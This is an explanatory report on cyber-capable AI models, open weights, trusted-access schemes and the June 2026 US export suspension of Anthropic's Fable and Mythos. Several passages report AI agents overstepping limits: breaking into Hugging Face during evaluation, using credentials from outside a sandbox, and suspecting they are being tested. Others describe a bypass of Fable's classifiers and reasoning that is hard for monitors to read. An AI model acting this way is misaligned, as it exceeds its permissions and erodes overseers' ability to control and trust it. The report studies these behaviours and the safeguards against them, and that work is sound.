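# Cyber-capable AI models from the United States, China and Japan, and what open weights mean for control

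## What makes an AI model cyber-capable, and what are open weights?

A cyber-capable AI model is a general or specialised model that can find, exploit or repair software flaws with little human help. Most are large language models that also write essays and office code. During 2026 the best became good enough at security work that governments began to treat access to them as a national security matter. The strongest come from American companies, which keep them on servers they control. Chinese companies publish somewhat weaker models for anyone to download, and the Japanese company Sakana AI sells a system that coordinates other firms' models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, test models for their governments.

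### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow. For example, a customer of a web shop clicks a link to see an invoice, and the page's address ends in the invoice number (TPX-10457 in CodePath's *Insecure Direct Object Reference*). The customer changes the last digit and presses enter. If the shop's software fetches whatever invoice has that number without checking whose it is, another customer's invoice appears. Security people call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. It is a type of broken access control, which tops the 2025 OWASP list of web-application risks.

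Finding this flaw means noticing a missing check. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reproduces a faulty function that takes a number from the web address, fetches the matching user record and returns it. No single line is wrong, so a scanner that looks for dangerous commands has nothing to flag. A model has to work out what the application should have checked at that point, often by following the permission code across several files. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools and has tested many models on this flaw. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), its August test, used four codebases in which human reviewers had confirmed 144 cases. The best model working from a plain prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 38.2% of them, and roughly a quarter of its reports were false alarms.

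A suspected flaw needs to be confirmed because the check that seems to be missing may be in code that runs before the page does. A tester can settle this by opening two customer accounts, logging in to one and requesting the other's invoice.

An exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that turns a vulnerability into access or control. In the invoice example, it can be a short program that counts up through the invoice numbers and saves each page. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a joint advisory from American and Australian security agencies, warns that attackers do this at scale with automated tools. It lists a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files from one American organisation.

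Exploiting this flaw is sometimes trivial once it has been found. It is harder if the shop uses long random identifiers instead of consecutive numbers, as CISA recommends. The check is still missing, so a model that reports it has found a real vulnerability, but an attacker can't exploit it from the report alone because nobody can guess another customer's identifier. The attacker also needs to find a page that leaks identifiers, perhaps a list of product reviews with order references in its hidden data, and recognize that such an ordinary page is useful.

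Joining flaws in this way is called chaining, and a chain can have several steps. The invoices contain e-mail addresses. A second missing check, on the page where customers change their e-mail address, lets the attacker take over accounts, and one of them may belong to an administrator.

The gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it is usually greater for flaws in how programs handle memory, and there are decent measurements of it. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI agents (models that act through software tools) on 100 tasks built from real, historical vulnerabilities in 53 open-source projects. Each agent received the compiled program from before and after its repair, but no source code or description of the flaw. To score for finding, the agent had to supply an input that made the old version fail but left the repaired one running. To score for exploiting,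 it had to break into a running copy of the program and retrieve a secret. The researchers read the logs to exclude results obtained by cheating.

| Agent and model | Found the flaw | Exploited the program | Got no further than a crash, on the 22 tasks that at least one agent exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 88% | 20% | 2 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 85% | 6% | 13 |
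| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 64% | 0% | 17 |

The two American agents are almost equally good at finding flaws, but one is much better at exploiting them. Some crashes can't be exploited, so the last column covers only the 22 tasks where an exploit certainly existed. Wijayadi and colleagues break exploitation into four stages: trigger the fault, corrupt memory, gain control over what the corruption does, then use that control to reach the goal. The agents mostly got through the first two. On a flaw in Apache Arrow, a data-processing library, all three produced the same kind of crash. Claude concluded that the flaw only allowed it to read memory, and Kimi never got a useful overwrite. Codex rearranged its input until the program wrote past the end of a buffer, traced what the damage would affect later, and took control there. However, Codex had exploited its 20 programs under lenient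 conditions. When the researchers rebuilt them with standard compiler protections, it exploited two, though some of that drop may come from variation between runs.

Explaining how an exploit would work is an even weaker ability. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it to describing a lockpick rather than making one and trying it. The essay objects that people cited a study by researchers at AISLE as evidence for much more than it claimed. The study had tested only whether models could explain an exploit.

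A real intrusion takes many steps, so testers measure whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network, called a cyber range. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one of AISI's ranges, which has 32 steps across about 20 machines and which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. At the start of December 2026, AISI reported on a harder range with modern protections and no planted route through. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI listed many caveats, including that no human defenders were watching, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave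 the models a better starting position than the designers intended.

Repairing the invoice page takes one check, that the invoice belongs to the customer who is logged in. CISA wants such a check on every request for sensitive data, with access refused by default. But a patch can easily cover the web page and miss the PDF download, or lock out the shop's own accounts department. How well models score on repair depends on how strictly their patches are tested. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), which concerns programs that run on blockchains, leaves repair out of its tests, arguing that most of the difficulty lies in finding the flaw, since GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% on repair once it had a hint about which mechanism was broken. *PatchBench* (2026) questions high repair scores. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the repair tasks in an existing test called SEC-bench, but it may have memorised the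 published fixes, and a patch could pass by suppressing one known crash while breaking something else.

Attackers and defenders both use these skills. The shop's tester and the thief send the same request for the same invoice, but only the tester has permission. *BountyBench* (2025), which sets exploiting and patching as separate tasks, notes that cyber agents can support both sides. A patch can also help an attacker if the target has not installed it yet. On 20 of the CyberBinGym tasks, Codex exploited five when it could compare the patched program with the old one, and two when it could not. A defender without source code can make the same comparison to decide which updates are urgent.

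### Weights, harnesses and safeguards

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training and then determine how the model responds to input. Ding and Anderson call them "internal settings" in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. A file of weights does nothing until a computer runs it. For security work, the model also needs a harness, the software around it that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks results. Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code are harnesses for programming in general. Semgrep's harness is narrower, listing the points where a web application accepts requests and directing the model to them.

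The choice of harness greatly affects results. In Semgrep's August test, the share of known flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses. Semgrep sells a harness, so its result calls for some caution, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise found that agents with the best harnesses (called scaffolds in the report) reliably beat minimally equipped models at software engineering. A cyber test score therefore measures a model and its harness together. Orchestration adds another layer, in which one trained model divides a task among several others and combines their answers. Sakana AI's system works this way.

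A closed model's weights stay with the developer, so users can reach the model only through a service the developer controls. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has kept out of general release, is closed. An open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. Developers can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and requires only the closed model's answers.

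People often call open-weight models open source, as NVIDIA does in its catalogue entry for GLM-5.2, but AISI reserves the term for models whose code, parameters and training data are all freely available. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights under the permissive MIT licence, along with some of its training software, but Semgrep points out that the training data and full pipeline behind such models generally stay private. Source code lets someone read what a program does and rebuild it, whereas someone with only a model's weights can run and alter the model but cannot see what it learned from or recreate it from scratch. Not every licence is as permissive as MIT, and Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that open weights do not necessarily come with an unrestricted right to modify and redistribute them.

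Developers use two kinds of safeguard to limit misuse. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the weights, so they come with every copy. System-level safeguards include classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans, and they work only while the developer or a host controls access. In the invoice example, a request to test for the flaw can read the same from a tester as from a thief, so refusing it blocks both. A company that knows its customers may be able to tell them apart, which is the basis for trusted access, a scheme in which only vetted users get a model's full cyber capabilities. AISI notes that once the weights are public, nobody can apply system-level safeguards to every copy, and anyone who has a copy can often undo the refusals.

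Anyone can download GLM-5.2, but very few people own a machine that runs it well. *GLM-5*, Z.ai's page for the series, links to the files on two public sites. vLLM is a program that runs such models, and its set-up guide, *GLM-5.2*, gives the size as about 743 billion parameters. That takes 743 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or about 1.5 terabytes at full precision, which uses two bytes. An ordinary external disk can hold either version, but running the model also requires a lot of fast memory. The model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and for every token the chips have to read billions of parameters from memory. GLM-5.2 is a "mixture of experts", which uses only about 39 billion of its parameters for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so all 743 billion have to be in fast memory. The guide gives a minimum of 893 gigabytes for the one-byte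 version, and its standard set-up is a server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerator chips of 141 gigabytes each. Full precision takes 1,786 gigabytes and more than one server. People without such a server can rent one or pay a hosting company by use. One run of Semgrep's August test with GLM-5.2, on a commercial host, cost $4.29. For most users, the hardware is therefore more an expense than a barrier. But chips, unlike the model's files, have to be physically moved across borders, and the US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

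### Main events, April to November 2026

- April: Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has observed.
- June: Washington puts export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and later lifts them, as SC Media reports.
- 16 June: Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2, by Semgrep's account.
- 23 June: Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now'*, reports a Five Eyes warning that AI models specialised for cyber attacks are only months away.
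- By July: Sakana AI announces Fugu Ultra, and the Chinese firm 360 Security Technology announces Tulongfeng, according to SC Media.
- August: Z.ai makes GLM-5.3 open-weight after security reviews, Ding and Anderson report.
- October: CrowdStrike says hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, also according to Ding and Anderson.
- 16 October: China proposes export controls on AI models, the subject of ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).
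- Late October: a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures gets the name "Black October", which Lambert (2026) discusses in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*
- 5 November: OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Cyber, at first for a few approved customers, as Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.
- 16 November: the US Commerce Department restricts AI chip sales to third-party data centres abroad, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.
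- 20 November: a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners finds Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy.
- November: the research group Epoch AI puts the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

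## What have American developers built, and whom do they let use it?

Anthropic and OpenAI make the strongest American cyber-capable models, and each sells its best model in two forms. Anyone can buy a version that refuses most offensive security work, while customers who pass the company's checks can get one that does it. Google competes for the same security customers, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, and has its own cyber variant, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber.

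### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its security skills to how well it writes and reasons about code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scheme that let eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could do the same. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

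The announcement included three examples. In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also chained several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic says the maintainers have patched all of these. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against it.

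Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was an early tester. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's account that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview, whereas work with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Schneier called the number extraordinary, but it does not measure severity. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports that the official advisory for the release credits Claude with only three of more than 40 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities), which suggests that many of the 271 were minor. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of them. On that account, Mythos's contribution was to do a large quantity of expert-level work in a few weeks.

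### From finding to fixing

In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's delivery infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can't check most of these findings because the partners were mostly searching their own code and Anthropic withholds details for up to 90 days. This delay is an industry convention meant to keep attackers from learning of a flaw before users have the fix.

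The record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic has been scanning itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard that combines those from Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| A Claude model flagged a possible vulnerability | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
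| The software's maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers responded | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 skipped the outside check and went straight to maintainers, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Only 1,862 had been through a security firm, so thousands of confirmed findings had not yet reached anyone who could fix them. Maintainers had released fixes for about 12% of the reports, or less than 2% of everything the models flagged, and those fixes protect only the users who install them.

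The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose to 6% (97 of 1,596) by 22 May, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic says the pace is slow because people have to reproduce each bug and write it up, and because many open-source maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also thinks it misses some fixes, because maintainers don't always announce them.

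The security firm counts a bug as "confirmed" if it can reproduce the bug and judges it real, even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainers won't fix it, perhaps because the faulty code is normally out of an attacker's reach. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted 202 fixed and 245 withdrawn findings in Anthropic's published ledger after five months (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The count made him doubt the company's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real. The withdrawals can be compatible with that claim, since a real bug may still be a duplicate. But Anthropic's dashboard also listed 421 fixes when the ledger listed 202, and the broad definition of "confirmed" doesn't explain that difference.

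His figures on severity are more damaging. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity classes, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Anthropic's own figures from May show a similar gap. Reviewers agreed with the rating for 1,094 of the 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. It seems reasonable to discount the model's own counts of serious flaws by about 40%, which still leaves a very large number.

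Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, despite his earlier enthusiasm. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details. Part of that objection has since weakened, because by November the dashboard listed dozens of named flaws that anyone can look up, in projects including OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel.

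### Fable and Mythos: one model, two sets of safeguards

On 2 June Anthropic opened Glasswing to another 150 organisations, bringing the total to about 200, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported. The new organisations included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Anthropic said in the announcement that a general release would need highly robust safeguards. It said that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had, but it put a Mythos-class model on general sale a week later.

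That model was Claude Fable 5, released together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. With Fable, classifiers screen each request, and an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers those that look like risky security or biology work. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, gave Reuters the example of a college student who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in a software package, teiss reported. Fable would refuse, and the student would get Opus 4.8's response instead. Anthropic said this fallback occurs in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Mythos 5 doesn't have these blocks, but Anthropic at first offered it only to Glasswing members. Both models went offline for a time that month, when Washington restricted their export.

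Because the blocks sit outside the model, Anthropic can adjust them and still keep the pairing. Fable 5.2, released with Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 had, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It still refuses to write exploits or carry out penetration tests, which are attempts to break into a system with the owner's permission. Anthropic says the looser safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Outsiders can't easily check this, since a fall in blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks.

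Access to the unblocked models has widened considerably since April. On 6 October Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for reduced blocking, into three tiers, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. The programme also covers the company's general models, which makes sense given their ability: on Anthropic's test of rediscovering 1,829 known flaws, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off did slightly better than Mythos 5.1. Large customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without going through the programme, inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code and tracks the fixes. Prices have fallen too. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for the latest version.

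### OpenAI's models and the Critical level

OpenAI instead trains separate cyber models on top of its general ones, so its restricted product differs from its public one in its weights as well as its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that success on capture-the-flag exercises, which are practice hacking puzzles, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in 2026, and CyberMaterial reported that an updated version went to about 30 partners in June. GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, came out on 10 August, and GPT-6 Cyber, built on GPT-6 Astra, came out on 5 November.

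OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The relevant grades here are High and Critical. Under the 2025 version, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach Critical. The model can find zero-days (flaws the software's developers don't know about) of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

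OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical, and in September it said that Astra was. With the August announcement, OpenAI began requiring staff to test Astra in isolated environments with restricted network access, strengthened the protection and encryption of the weights, and paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the new rules. It also set up automated monitors that cover everything Astra does as an agent, read its written reasoning and can trigger an interruption.

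Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI sold Astra widely despite its Critical label, in a form that can do defensive tasks, and restricted access to its more powerful cyber capabilities. In practice, Critical has meant stronger controls and two levels of access. The article also reports that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol overall but was harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions. That is a weakness in one of the controls, because OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning.

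GPT-6 Cyber is also rated Critical. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). International Business Times Australia reports that 588 of the Linux flaws were new, but cautions that there has been little independent verification. The Firefox result is better supported because Mozilla itself classified all 81 vulnerabilities as high severity, which also means the count is not directly comparable with April's 271. Mozilla had missed these flaws during a year of checking the same code with several generations of AI models. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, praised GPT-6 Cyber when it launched and then praised Mythos 5.2 a few days later, saying it had found roughly twice what Mythos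 5.1 did. Both quotations promoted a product, but Mozilla has to fix the flaws the models find, and it keeps using both.

### Getting access through Daybreak

OpenAI introduced Daybreak, its trusted-access scheme, in May (The Hacker News, 2026) and divided it into two tiers, Blue and Red, in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains how the tiers work.

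If the tester from the web-shop example asks the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol for help, either its classifiers or its trained refusals can stop her, even though her work is legitimate.

People can apply to Daybreak as individuals or through their employers, provided the work is authorised. OpenAI verifies each applicant's identity, checks the security of their account, restricts what they may use the model for and requires a legal attestation. It then monitors their use. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password alone.

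Blue access removes the classifiers, but the model's trained refusals remain. OpenAI recommends this tier for most defenders, and it suits code review, malware analysis, incident response and patch testing. A defender who needs to develop exploits has to request Red access, which provides a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. The company measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as building an exploit chain or bypassing a login.

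| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on these requests, because the refusals came from the weights. One of OpenAI's sample prompts is a request for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved in Chrome. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it. Criminals would want that tool too, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95% of such requests, so preventing misuse at this tier depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI has picked trustworthy customers and notices when one of them misuses the model.

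OpenAI added further limits with GPT-6 Cyber. By default, requests through the programming interface must come from networks that OpenAI has approved, and the company blocks requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. It first gave access to selected Red customers and plans to extend it to the rest.

Vetting customers doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on this kind of behaviour. GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs without special safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Anthropic gave its models tasks that mostly couldn't be solved from inside their sandbox, an isolated environment that it had deliberately made weak. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39%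 of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Both are large improvements, as measured by the developers' own tests. Anthropic cautions that Mythos 5.2 suspects more often than other recent Claude models that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Ties to defence and intelligence agencies

When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic said it was discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials, and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. It deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the government, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. After the June export restrictions, it needed government approval to restore access for a set of American organisations.

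The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, has tested Mythos, Anthropic's most sensitive model. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, Anthropic has also placed around half a dozen engineers inside the agency. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, a decision that led to a lawsuit.

OpenAI's known ties to the government are mostly about testing and defence. The company told partners in June that it was talking to the government about its cyber models and future releases, and in August it said government agencies would test Astra. It is also working to expand partnerships with national laboratories on testing industrial systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in helping the government with this work, because it can restrict their sales and is also a potential customer.

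### Is restricted release a good idea?

Both companies defend it by arguing that other developers will soon have equally capable models, and some may release them without safeguards, so defenders should have the chance to find and fix flaws in their software first. Mozilla is the best example of this working. It got early access, has engineers who know the code, and could ship the fixes directly to its users.

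The head start has helped open-source software much less. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail by six to seven months on cyber tasks. If that applies to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would come around October or November. By then maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Companies can repair their own code faster. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks using Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. This suggests that the number of people available to make repairs matters at least as much as who has the best model.

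Restricting access also gives the developers a new power over security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that these firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models, which Anthropic and OpenAI help decide. A firm without access may sell a weaker service than a rival that has it. Forrester, a consultancy, adds that using Mythos takes a large budget as well as approval, and expects the gap between rich and poor defenders to widen.

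Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the company's fund of $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited means. Subsidies should help with the price, but they won't help much at a small hospital that has nobody to fix the flaws a model finds.

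Allied countries are in a weaker position than Glasswing's international membership suggests. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the organisations that joined in June came from some 15 countries, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also had access. Anthropic declined to name the new members, so it is hard to know who was left out. The export restrictions later that month showed that Washington could interrupt members' access. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best home for work like Glasswing, but in October it moved the members into its own verification programme.

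## Why did the United States cut off foreign access to two of its own models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. Amazon had since reported a way around Fable's safeguards, and the department said the risk of the models reaching foreign military intelligence services was unacceptable. Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor. It couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable stayed off until 1 July.

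### From launch to shutdown

On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for new models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who would also get the model early, according to S&P Global (2026). The order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Anthropic says the government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

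Fable 5 went on sale on Tuesday 9 June. That Thursday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned someone in the administration about a weakness in the model. Officials referred publicly only to a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had good reasons not to raise a false alarm.

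The order reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg also reported that the letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, estimates that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

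Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners in that time. R Street points out that people opened accounts with an e-mail address and a form that didn't ask for their nationality. Anyone can also disguise their location with a commercial VPN. Blocking users abroad wouldn't have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a Canadian visiting Chicago. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

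### Was the bypass dangerous?

Most of the public detail about Amazon's finding comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in playing it down. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company also said that it had reviewed a demonstration in which the bypass turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

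Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The first statement hadn't mentioned the exploit code. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

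These results make it unlikely that the answers Amazon obtained gave an attacker anything new. They are weaker evidence that the method was harmless, because a bypass that produces an easy exploit might also produce a hard one. Anthropic says this bypass couldn't produce a hard one. The company sets Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error, and says the bypass only got answers to requests within that margin. It also says nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

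The administration described a much more serious problem, saying that the bypass gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos, according to CNN. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Both accounts of that conversation could be true if the government had shown Anthropic as little as the company claims.

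In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said at a House hearing in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

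However, Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers didn't think Fable was poorly protected originally. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about severity.

The government could still have been right to act before it was sure. Loveless (2026) makes this case from an export lawyer's point of view in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed that a bypass could put serious cyber capabilities in foreign hands, the cautious course was to stop access at once and argue about the technical merits later. The comparison with GPT-5.5 doesn't fully answer this argument, because officials were worried about the stronger model underneath Fable, and GPT-5.5 has no such model underneath. But a suspension on this scale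 also hurt defenders. By Sunday more than 80 security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. This doesn't prove that Commerce acted out of spite, but it made the department's silence about its evidence more damaging.

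### The partial return of Mythos, and the request to OpenAI

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, saying talks had "yielded significant progress". Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

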